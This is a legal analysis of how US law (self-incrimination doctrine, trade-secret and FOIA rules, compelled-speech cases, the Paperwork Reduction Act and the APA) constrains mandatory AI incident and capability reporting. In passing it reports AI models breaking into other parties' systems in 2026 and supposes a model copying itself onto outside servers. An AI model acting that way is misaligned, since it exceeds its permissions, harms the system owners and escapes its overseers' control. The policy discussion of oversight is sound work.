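A developer that reports a break-in by its model may give prosecutors evidence against itself. It can't refuse to report on that ground, because the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that the person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that person, although prosecutors may not tell the jury who produced them.

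Employees keep the privilege against self-incrimination for their own testimony. An engineer who may have committed a crime can refuse to write a personal account of the incident, but the company must then find someone else to answer from its records.

Even individuals have less protection for records that the law makes them keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to produce sales records required under wartime price controls, even though the records could help convict him. This "required-records" doctrine applies when a law has an essentially regulatory purpose, the business would ordinarily keep such records, and the records have some public aspect. It does not apply to laws aimed at people already suspected of crime, such as the registration duty for gamblers that the Court refused to enforce in 1968. AI development is a lawful business, so the doctrine should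 cover mandatory incident logs. It would matter mainly for a developer who works alone, because a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination.

Representative Moran's proposal to keep incident reports out of evidence against the developer is therefore a policy choice. The Constitution does not require it.

### Trade secrets and public-records law

Unpublished test results and training plans can be trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law protects them as such. Whether disclosing them was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted them. From 1972 to 1978, a statute guaranteed confidentiality, so later disclosure of data submitted in that period could be a taking. After 1978, the statute specified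 what the agency could disclose, and companies accepted those terms when they applied for permission to sell a pesticide, so disclosure under those terms was not a taking. The usual remedy for a taking was compensation, not an order stopping the disclosure.

An AI reporting law should therefore make clear from the start what the government may publish. If an administration broke a promise of confidentiality, developers would have a strong claim for compensation.

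A law that warned developers from the start that their information could be published would be safer, but *Monsanto* does not guarantee that courts would uphold it. Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticides in return for its data, while a developer needs no federal license to release a model. The Supreme Court refused in *Horne* to treat the ordinary right to sell produce as a special government benefit. In 2002, a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

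The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, is less sympathetic to such claims. Judge Koh's opinion in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report large price increases. The state posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The companies argued that any use of that exception would be a taking. By December 2023 they had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had published none of them. The court rejected the takings claim, and even Judge Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed on that point.

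Whether a company's reports stay secret also depends on public-records law. FOIA exempts from disclosure trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a company. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information qualifies as confidential at least when the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most unpublished red-team results would meet that test. Separate exemptions cover classified information and records that another statute shields, including section 705 responses.

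These exemptions allow an agency to withhold a report but do not require it to. The federal Trade Secrets Act removes most of that discretion by making it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. A company can also sue to stop a release. However, the agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. A journalist who requested an incident report might learn when a break-in happened and roughly what kind it was, but not how it was done.

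### Facts published to the world

A company that must publish information about its products can claim that the government is compelling it to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result then depends heavily on which of three standards the court applies.

| Standard | Where courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
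| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

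The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that fact, because a business has only a minimal interest in withholding accurate information about its own services.

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Court limited that leniency. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled 5–4 against the state. It held that the lenient standard did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The majority said it was not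 questioning the legality of purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

Lower courts have since found that scientific disputes, as well as political ones, can make a required disclosure controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law requiring a developer to announce that its model could help terrorists build a biological weapon might fail for the same reason. A law requiring the developer to publish the model's score on a named biology test would be much more likely to be upheld, because the score is a fact even if experts disagree about what it means.

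The first major test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must address 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Jesus Bernal's March order refusing to block the law. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

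Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once there is more evidence about whether the summaries help consumers. He rejected its argument that "high-level summary" was too vague, because a list of required topics follows the phrase. A similar list would help defend a capability-reporting law against the same argument.

The company's trade-secret claim has gone no better so far. LawAI recounts xAI's argument that disclosure destroys the value of its secrets, but Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes Bernal's finding that the claim was unlikely to succeed as pleaded. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. That weakens xAI's case but does not prove that its data sources are equally harmless to reveal. Mondaq also notes that the law covers systems released before its enactment.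 This may be xAI's best takings argument, because their developers had no warning when they chose their data.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared skeptical of the company's position and cited the court's recent rulings on drug pricing and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported, so the law remains in effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could also endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A broad loss for California looks unlikely after that hearing, but a win on the preliminary injunction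 would not end the lawsuit.

The drug-pricing ruling the judges cited was *Stolfi*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated the price reports as commercial speech and upheld them under intermediate scrutiny. The climate ruling came on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Business groups had challenged two California laws. One, SB 253, makes companies with over $1 billion in revenue disclose three kinds of greenhouse gas emissions:

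- Scope 1 emissions, from sources the company owns or controls;
- Scope 2 emissions, from the energy it buys;
- Scope 3 emissions, from others in its value chain, such as suppliers and customers.

The Ninth Circuit allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting to proceed but found the Scope 3 requirement likely unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. The judges also credited studies finding that such reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Scope 3 figures depend on what other companies do, so the majority considered them noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

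Requiring a developer to disclose its tests of a model it sells closely resembles requiring a company to disclose its Scope 1 emissions. The comparison is weaker for a model the developer uses only internally, since no customer needs the results, although investors might. A duty to investigate and publish how customers misuse a model would be more like a duty to disclose Scope 3 emissions. A legislature could reduce the constitutional risk by requiring developers to report only misuse they already know about.

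AI laws also lack the kind of evidence that helped California defend its emissions rules. No study shows that publishing red-team results reduces harm by a particular percentage. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court rejected a separate justification, that the rules would prevent misleading speech, because the record did not support it. A legislature would therefore be wise to hold hearings on the 2026 break-ins and on reporting in other industries before passing a law.

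Even Scope 1 and 2 reporting could still be blocked. The lower court must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. It probably can, because the statute expressly provides for severing invalid parts, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. But Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked all of SB 253, reasoning that emissions data do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. The parties could seek rehearing, and the full trial is still to come. A separate lawsuit against both climate laws began in October 2025, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements*.

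The Supreme Court may also reconsider these rules. The drug companies have asked it to review *Stolfi*, and their petition raises both the free-speech and trade-secret questions (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*). In June 2026, the justices asked the federal government for its views (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the Court took the case and ruled broadly for the companies, mandatory publication of AI test results would become much harder to defend.

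### Opinions and judgments about risk

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on their content moderation. They had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and the state published the reports. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked that part of the law. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but not to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" in the state's own categories.

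The same court blocked another California law that year, which made online services assess the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The state had to keep these assessments confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. Confidentiality is therefore a much better defense for a law that requires companies to report facts than for one that requires them to give opinions.

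The 2026 climate ruling extended this reasoning to business risks. California's other climate law, SB 261, would make companies with over $500 million in revenue publish reports on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The Ninth Circuit found the whole law likely unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster explains that companies would have to predict uncertain events, including future legislation and lawsuits, and make value judgments about how climate change should affect their business. The court thought the state could encourage voluntary reports instead.

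Before that ruling, *What you don't know can hurt you*, in the legal newsletter partoftheappeal, read *Stolfi* to mean that the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to reporting duties only if they require a political or ideological statement. That reading now looks too narrow, since reporting a supplier's emissions is not a political or ideological statement.

A duty to assess catastrophic AI risk has much in common with SB 261. It requires developers to predict whether a model will contribute to a disaster and to make a value judgment about whether the risk is acceptable. People also disagree sharply about how serious these risks are. A developer could also argue that less restrictive alternatives exist, because CAISI already tests models with developers' consent.

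California or Congress could reasonably reply that a developer assessing its own model is closer to doing product-safety engineering than to commenting on climate policy or hate speech. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and voluntary testing is a weak substitute because a developer can stop cooperating just when the results become alarming. These arguments might save a narrow duty to assess particular dangers, but current Ninth Circuit law favors a developer that must publish a general judgment.

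Not every required explanation counts as an opinion of this kind. Oregon's rules require a narrative explanation of why a drug's price rose, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the reporting requirement. Courts have also applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule that made companies disclose their reasons for buying back shares, as Sokhansanj and Arnold point out. A law that required a developer to publish its existing safety policy and report whether it had followed it would therefore be much less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one that required it to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

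### Three sample clauses

The table ranks three possible clauses from least to most exposed to a constitutional challenge. The ratings assume that the Supreme Court does not change the rules.

| Sample clause | Exposure |
|---|---|
| **Training-run notice.** At least 14 days before starting a training run above 10²⁶ operations, a developer shall tell the department, in confidence, the start date, the expected number of operations and the location of the computers. | Low |
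| **Incident report.** Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that its model has entered another party's computer system without permission, a developer shall tell the department what happened, which model was involved and how the developer has responded. | Low to moderate |
| **Risk statement.** Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall publish the likelihood that the model will contribute to a catastrophe and explain why that risk is acceptable. | High |

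The training-run notice is the safest because it covers a few definite facts about the developer's own operations. Even a planned start date is a fact about the company's plans rather than a prediction. *Morton Salt* and *California Bankers* strongly support the notice against a Fourth Amendment challenge. The main danger is a leak, which could reveal a developer's schedule to competitors and might lead to a claim for compensation.

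The incident report also covers mostly facts, and *Stolfi* supports asking for an explanation of what happened. The requirement is somewhat more open to legal challenge because a report may contain users' conversations, information about the victim or evidence of a crime. The department could reduce the risk by asking for a description first and using a subpoena or warrant for user data. The clause should also let a developer answer "not yet known" so it does not have to guess the cause within 72 hours. The developer would have stronger speech and trade-secret claims if the department published every report in full.

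The risk statement requires the developer to publish a prediction and a value judgment, the two features that counted against SB 261 in court. A court following the climate ruling would probably apply strict scrutiny and block the requirement. Sending the statement to the department in confidence would protect trade secrets, but the ruling on children's risk assessments suggests that it would not solve the free-speech problem.

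A safer version would require the developer to publish which dangers it tested for, how it tested for them, what it found, and whether it followed its own safety policy. The public would still learn most of what it needs to judge the model. Drafters who want to keep the original wording should put it in a separate section and state that the rest of the law stays in force if a court strikes that section down, so that a successful challenge does not also end the incident reports.

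## The Paperwork Reduction Act and the steps of a lawful data demand

A data demand that a statute authorizes and the Constitution allows can still fail if the agency skips a procedural step. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA), a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons. In 2024, a compulsory survey of large computing facilities failed within weeks because a judge thought the agency had probably misused the Act's emergency exception.

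The Act also applies when answering is voluntary, so CAISI would need OMB's approval to send a standard questionnaire to a dozen developers. It probably would not need approval to test the developers' models itself, because OMB's rules generally exclude facts that an agency's own staff learn by direct observation.

### Clearance from start to finish

The approval process, known as clearance, starts inside the agency. OMB's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), require a review of the data-collection plan by an office independent enough of the program to judge it fairly. That office evaluates the need for the information, uses objective evidence to estimate the burden on respondents, plans how staff will use the answers and, where appropriate, tests the questions in a pilot.

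The agency then publishes a notice and gives the public 60 days to comment. People can say whether the agency needs the information, whether its burden estimate is accurate, and how it could make the questions clearer or easier to answer. If the questions are part of a proposed rule, the comment period for the rule can replace this one, provided the agency asks for comment on the same points.

Next, the agency must certify under 44 U.S.C. 3506(c)(3), with a supporting record, that, among other things, the information is necessary for its work and has practical utility, that it does not unnecessarily duplicate what the agency can reasonably get elsewhere, and that the office in charge has planned the resources to process the answers. For an AI survey, the agency would have to account for CAISI's test results and California's risk summaries, much as it would under section 705.

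The agency sends all this to OMB and publishes a second notice inviting comments to OMB within 30 days. OMB must allow those 30 days before it decides, and it must decide within 60. If OMB misses the deadline, the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* allows the agency to infer approval and collect the information for up to a year.

When OMB approves a collection, it assigns a control number, which the agency must display on the form. Approval lasts at most three years. To renew it, the agency must seek public comment again, apply at least 60 days before the expiry date and explain how it has used the answers so far. The agency may keep collecting while OMB considers the application.

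The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes clearance as a months-long process for any agency that wants to survey data centers. The table shows how long clearance would take for a new survey of AI capabilities if the agency took only ten days to address the first round of comments.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Agency publishes the 60-day notice | January 4, 2027 |
| Comment period ends | March 5, 2027 |
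| Agency certifies the survey, submits it to OMB and publishes the second notice | March 15, 2027 |
| OMB decides | Between April 14 and May 14, 2027 |
| Answers due, if the agency sends the survey at once and allows 30 days | Between May 14 and June 13, 2027 |
| Last day to apply for renewal, if OMB approved the survey on May 14 for three years | March 15, 2030 |

OMB also will not let an agency require reports more often than quarterly, or written answers in fewer than 30 days, unless a statute or another substantial need justifies it. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal stayed within both limits, with quarterly notices and a 30-day deadline for answers. A 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents would need an exception, but that should not be a serious obstacle, because in 2021 OMB approved NHTSA's crash-reporting requirement, which gave companies one day to report the worst crashes.

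### Ignoring an uncleared demand

Section 3512 of the Act, the public protection clause, is the main sanction against an agency that skips clearance. Nobody can be penalized for ignoring a covered demand if it displays no valid control number, or if the agency failed to tell respondents that they need not answer a demand without one. This is a complete defense, which a company can raise at any time, before the agency or in court. OMB's rules define "penalty" to include court orders as well as fines, so a court apparently could not enforce an uncleared section 705 survey.

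Attempts to use the defense have failed "almost without exception", according to *Paperwork Reduction Act*, an overview by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedure. The only two successes the overview identifies involved people who had mined on Forest Service land without filing a plan of operations.

One reason is that the clause does not excuse a duty that Congress itself imposed. People who filed no tax returns have argued that the forms lacked a valid control number, and federal appeals courts have rejected the argument because the tax code itself requires a return. Among the bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would itself require developers to report an incident within 72 hours, so a missing control number probably would not excuse a failure to report. Under Representative Moran's bill, the duty depends on a regulation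 that designates the covered models, so a developer would have a better chance of using the defense.

### Counting to ten in a small industry

The ten-person threshold matters much more for frontier AI than for an industry with thousands of companies. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered at most 15 companies, so an agency could question a large share of the industry without reaching ten.

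The definition in 5 CFR 1320.3(c) makes it harder for an agency to stay below ten persons. The agency must count everyone it sends the questions to within any 12-month period, plus independent entities that are likely to receive them from the original recipients. Separately incorporated subsidiaries count, so a letter to six companies could reach ten persons if four of them each passed it to one subsidiary. A company's employees and the contractors it hires to help it answer do not count.

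Two further provisions make it harder for an agency to avoid clearance when an industry is small. OMB presumes that questions sent to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" involve ten or more persons. A reporting duty in a rule of general applicability is "deemed" to involve ten or more, however few companies it affects. The different verbs suggest that an agency could rebut the presumption by showing that the industry has fewer than ten members, but could not avoid clearance for a rule that way.

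| Demand | Does it need clearance? |
|---|---|
| Identical letters to six of 15 frontier developers | No, if they do not pass the questions to four or more other entities |
| Identical letters to the only six frontier developers | Yes, unless the agency rebuts the presumption |
| Identical letters to six developers in January and four more in September | Yes |
| A rule for every developer above 10²⁶ operations, when only three qualify | Yes |
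| A question to one developer about one incident | No |

A letter to six companies is therefore the quickest lawful way to get answers, but the agency chooses the recipients without hearing from the public and may miss the developer with the most serious problem. Developers could also dispute what counts as the "industry", since six companies might be nearly all frontier developers but only a tiny fraction of software companies. A general rule takes months longer, but it also covers developers the agency has never heard of.

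An agency can also avoid clearance by investigating a particular company. OMB's rules exempt an investigation of specific individuals or entities once the agency has opened a case file on them, but they do not exempt a general investigation of an industry. After Anthropic disclosed its break-ins in July 2026, an agency with authority over the matter could have opened a file on Anthropic and sent it detailed questions at once. The exemption would not have covered sending the same questions to every AI company.

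### How the Commerce Department cleared its AI survey

The public record does not show whether or how the department obtained clearance for the mandatory survey it sent to AI developers on January 26, 2024. In its September 2024 Federal Register proposal, the department cited an existing clearance, OMB control number 0694-0119, but only as the one it intended to use for the later reporting rule. That clearance already covered the department's section 705 surveys, so it is the most likely basis for the January survey too. Alternatively, the department may have sent the survey to so few companies that it considered clearance unnecessary.

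Relying on a general clearance would have been quick but open to challenge. The proposal describes surveys mostly about employment, supply chains, finances and production, sometimes with "a few non-standard questions". Questions about biological weapons tests and self-replication would have been almost entirely non-standard. An agency may not substantively change an approved collection without submitting the change to OMB, and a developer could have argued that adding these questions was such a change. The department also saw no need to revise the general clearance's burden estimate to account for the rule.

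### The White House's power to refuse

OMB must decide whether a collection is necessary before approving it. If OMB finds the collection unnecessary "for any reason", the agency cannot go ahead. The president appoints the director of OMB, so the White House can stop most agency surveys without changing the statutes that authorize them.

OMB can also reopen an approval later if circumstances have changed or the agency's burden estimate was materially wrong. For good cause, it may suspend approval of a collection that no agency rule specifically requires, as it did in 2017 with the collection of employers' pay data. The agency must then stop collecting the data. Even if OMB does neither, an approval lasts at most three years and a presidential term lasts four, so every administration gets at least one chance to refuse a renewal.

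A reporting duty in a final rule is harder for OMB to remove. If OMB has proper notice of a proposed rule and does not comment within 60 days, it may not disapprove a collection that the rule specifically contains. If it objects at renewal, it must publish its reasons, tell the agency to reconsider the rule and normally extend the approval in the meantime. A duty in a statute is even harder to remove, because OMB's rules treat any collection that Congress specifically mandated as necessary. OMB can question only the details that Congress left to the agency.

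Independent commissions, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can override OMB's refusal by majority vote and collect the information for three years. The Commerce Department, NHTSA and CISA lack this power, so the FTC's section 6(b) authority is more attractive for a large AI survey, but only if a majority of commissioners will defy the White House.

The Supreme Court once placed a further limit on OMB, in *Dole v. United Steelworkers of America* (1990). The Labor Department had required employers to label hazardous chemicals, give workers data sheets about them and train workers in the dangers. OMB rejected three provisions because it thought they were not needed to protect workers. Seven justices held that the PRA gave OMB no power to do so. They reasoned that the Act concerned information an agency gathers for its own use, whereas a duty to warn workers was a way of protecting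 them, much like requiring gloves or banning the chemical.

Congress removed that limit in 1995 by expanding the definition of a collection to include information that people must disclose to third parties or the public. A federal rule requiring developers to publish their red-team results would not have needed OMB's clearance under *Dole*, but it would today. The case's principle that OMB has only the veto Congress gave it still holds. Where the Act sets a deadline or protects a final rule, an agency can still insist that OMB comply.

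### The emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners

The closest precedent for compulsory reporting of computing power concerns Bitcoin miners, who run warehouses full of computers that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle for a reward. In January 2024, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, decided not to wait for ordinary clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before measuring how much electricity miners use. Its initial estimates, published in February, were that they might use between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity.

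The PRA allows an exception for emergencies. The head of an agency must determine that it needs the information before the normal periods expire and that the information is essential to the agency's mission. The agency must also show that it cannot reasonably follow the normal procedure for at least one of three reasons:

- public harm is reasonably likely if it does;
- an unanticipated event has occurred;
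- the normal procedure is reasonably likely to disrupt the collection or make the agency miss a legal deadline.

On January 24, EIA asked OMB for emergency approval of Form EIA-862, a mandatory monthly survey of miners, and OMB agreed within days. EIA cited public harm, arguing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, that a rising Bitcoin price might encourage more mining just as a cold snap was raising electricity demand, and that the combination could unsettle power markets. The miners replied that they are among the first users to shut down when the grid is under strain. EIA set the first deadline for February 23. On February 9, it also began the ordinary approval process for a three-year version of the survey.

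The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued on February 22. They could not ignore the survey and rely on the public protection clause, because OMB's emergency approval had given the survey a control number. On February 23, EIA promised not to enforce the survey or share any answers before March 25.

The judge considered that promise inadequate and issued a temporary restraining order the same day. He noted in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) that EIA's promise did not bind the other defendants and did nothing to reduce the burden of filling in the form. EIA had estimated that the survey would take 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs swore that they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. After looking at the form, the judge called EIA's estimate "extremely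 inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

The judge also concluded that the facts EIA had offered fell "far short" of justifying an emergency, so its decision to use the emergency procedure was probably arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act. He barred the government from requiring the plaintiffs or their members to respond, collecting the survey's data, or sharing the answers it already had.

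OMB withdrew its approval three days later, and the parties settled on March 1. EIA agreed to destroy the data and to use ordinary notice and comment for any similar survey. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said that process could take a year or longer (Rowe 2024, *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash*).

### What the restraining order is worth as a precedent

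The order has little formal weight. A district judge's decision does not bind other judges, and this one came a day after the lawsuit began, before the government had filed a full response. The order was due to expire after 14 days and addressed only the likely outcome of the case. The case settled before the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, so no court decided whether the survey was unlawful.

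The judge did not consider whether an unanticipated event would have justified the emergency approval, because EIA had relied on public harm. He also did not question EIA's power to survey large users of electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office pointed out in a March 2026 letter that a 1974 statute expressly lets EIA require data from facilities engaged in major energy consumption. EIA probably had the legal authority for the survey, but it lost because of its procedure.

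The finding on irreparable harm is the most useful part for AI developers. It rests on Fifth Circuit decisions that treat unrecoverable compliance costs as irreparable harm. The Fifth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers Texas, so its decisions bind judges there, and a developer that can sue in Texas would have a good chance of meeting this part of the test. The developer would still have to show that the agency had probably broken the law, and courts have enforced the PRA's procedural steps but not its substantive standards.

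EIA has since taken the slower route. In March 2026, it began voluntary pilot studies of data centers, for which it identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. (EIA, 2026). EIA's head called the work "a data exploration exercise" (Reuters, *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*). Voluntary surveys can draw few responses. An earlier EIA pilot approached 50 data centers and got nine replies. In an April letter, EIA said it planned to follow the pilots with a mandatory survey under ordinary PRA procedures.

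The Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed the survey on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would be annual, cover data centers of one megawatt or more and have about 1,400 respondents. Comments close on January 26, 2027, 60 days after publication. The survey would cover any cluster near the Commerce Department's 2024 limit, because 100,000 chips using one kilowatt each would draw about 100 megawatts. The government would learn how much electricity a cluster uses, but not what models it trains.

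Congress may have strengthened EIA's position. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that on December 1 Congress passed a bill requiring EIA to add computing facilities to one of its existing forms. If the bill becomes law, OMB will have to treat the required data as necessary.

### What an agency would have to document in an AI emergency

Suppose a developer discovers that its model has copied itself onto outside servers, and the Commerce Department wants every other frontier developer to search its records for the same behavior within a week. The department would have a much stronger case for emergency clearance than one based on a rise in the price of Bitcoin, but it would still have to prove that case in writing.

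The department should start with a written account of what happened, when officials learned of it and why they had not expected it. This would let them rely on an unanticipated event as well as on public harm. They would have to move quickly. The 2026 break-ins would have supported this argument that August, but an agency that cited them in 2027 would have trouble explaining why it had not used the intervening months for ordinary clearance.

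The file should then identify the urgent decision that depends on the missing information. EIA's argument was weak because it described a possible strain on the grid but did not show convincingly how a survey would prevent it. The Commerce Department could explain that it would use the answers to warn network operators which systems to disconnect, and that a warning four months later would be useless. It would also need to cite the statute that makes such warnings part of its mission.

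The agency loses very little by giving an honest burden estimate. Forty hours is little work for a frontier developer if a model is loose on the internet, and EIA would probably have lost less credibility by admitting to 40 hours than by insisting on 30 minutes. The estimate must include the time a company spends searching its data. Anthropic had to search its past test runs to find its first three break-ins, so filling in the form might be the smallest part of the work. The department could first ask two or three developers to try the questions, since a test that small would not normally need clearance.

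The department must also show that it took all practicable steps to consult other agencies and the public. A day of recorded calls with CAISI, the developers and outside experts might be enough in a real crisis. In the same file, the department should justify the one-week deadline, explain why CAISI's existing data are inadequate and describe how officials will protect trade secrets.

Finally, the department should begin ordinary clearance on the same day if it expects to need the information for long. In 1996 Congress raised the statutory limit on an emergency collection from 90 days to 180, but OMB's rules still set it at 90. Ordinary clearance takes at least 90 days from the first notice, and 120 if OMB uses all its time, not counting the time the agency spends on the comments. Under the 90-day limit, the emergency approval would almost certainly expire before the ordinary one began. OMB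 can waive its own rules where the law permits, so the department should ask for the full 180 days in its original request.

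## How courts review a president's order to collect new data

A president who wants new information usually orders an agency to collect it and sets a deadline. The agency has to obey, but the APA still requires it to act reasonably and explain itself. In April 2026, a federal judge in Boston applied that rule to a compulsory survey of college admissions. He blocked the survey for the colleges that had sued, even though the agency probably had the power to conduct it.

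### A survey produced in 133 days

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the Department of Education, runs yearly surveys that colleges must complete if they take part in federal student aid programs. The department can fine a college up to $71,545 per violation or cut off its access to that aid.

On August 7, 2025, President Trump gave the department 120 days to expand these surveys. He wanted to know whether colleges still considered race in admissions after the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 2023. NCES responded with the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS). It required selective four-year colleges to report on everyone who applied, was admitted or enrolled, broken down by race, sex, test scores, family income and other characteristics. Colleges had to supply seven years of data, although none of the thirteen existing surveys had asked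 about past years.

When NCES made major changes in the past, expert panels normally reviewed the questions, colleges got a year's notice, and the first year was often optional. This time NCES dropped all three steps, according to Judge F. Dennis Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| NCES drafts a general description of the survey | August 7 to August 15 | 8 |
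| First comment period | August 15 to October 14 | 60 |
| NCES answers comments and finishes the questionnaire | October 14 to November 13 | 30 |
| Second comment period | November 13 to December 15 | 32 |
| OMB approves the survey and NCES opens it | December 15 to December 18 | 3 |

The comment periods took up 92 of the 133 days. That left 41 days to design the survey and deal with 3,462 comments on the first notice and 146 on the second. Colleges did not see the questions until November 13. NCES or its contractor then changed the reporting templates in January and again on February 17, a month before most answers were due. Several colleges got a virus warning when they tried to download a tool for submitting their data.

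Seventeen states with public universities sued on March 11, 2026. They claimed that NCES had exceeded its authority, violated the PRA and acted arbitrarily.

### The two claims that would probably fail

Saylor thought the states would probably lose on their argument that Congress had created NCES to produce neutral statistics, not to find colleges to prosecute. The statute directs NCES to collect information by race, gender and socioeconomic status when it will help people make educational and policy decisions, and an obvious use of such data is to look for discrimination. He suggested that a survey would not be neutral if it asked different questions of Berkeley and the University of Texas, but ACTS asked every covered college the same ones. NCES could also pass evidence of discrimination to officials who enforce the law.

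An AI developer would have a better chance with this claim, because the education statute names the kinds of data NCES wanted, while section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not mention AI or dangerous capabilities.

NCES had published its notices and obtained OMB's approval, so the states' PRA claim challenged the survey's substance, calling it unnecessary, duplicative and unclear. But the PRA requires only that the agency certify otherwise and provide a supporting record. Saylor concluded that a court can block a survey if the certification or the record is missing, but may not decide for itself whether the survey is necessary. He left open the possibility of a limited review of the agency's reasoning, which no other court appeared to have tried under the PRA.

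Developers who think a federal questionnaire duplicates CAISI's tests should therefore say so during the comment period. If the agency ignores their comments, they can argue that it acted arbitrarily, which is the argument that won the states their case.

### Why the deadline made the survey arbitrary

NCES repeatedly told commenters that it had no time to do what they asked. In the first round, 288 comments questioned the timeline, and NCES replied that the president and the secretary had set it. When commenters proposed a pilot, NCES answered that the schedule made its usual expert panels "infeasible" and that neither directive provided for a pilot. It promised to consider technical suggestions after the first collection, which was the largest.

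Saylor objected that nobody had explained why the survey had to be ready in 120 days, and that NCES had rejected every slower alternative "solely in order to achieve an arbitrary and unexplained deadline". NCES also missed the deadline by 13 days, which makes it harder to believe that the deadline ruled out those alternatives. Saylor did not hold that NCES had to keep its panels or its pilot year. Agencies may generally choose their own procedures, and a president may set a deadline.

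The government replied that expert panels were optional, that colleges already tracked most of the data and that a help desk could answer colleges' questions. Saylor noted that NCES had offered these points only after ruling out the alternatives. They were ways to reduce the damage from a rushed survey and did not justify rushing it.

NCES had also ignored its own shrinking staff. The president had ordered the department to prepare for closure, and NCES had gone from about 100 employees to three by the states' count, or 13 by the government's. When commenters asked how it would cope, NCES said that it and its contractor were confident they could, but it did not mention the cuts. Saylor treated this as further evidence that the decision was arbitrary.

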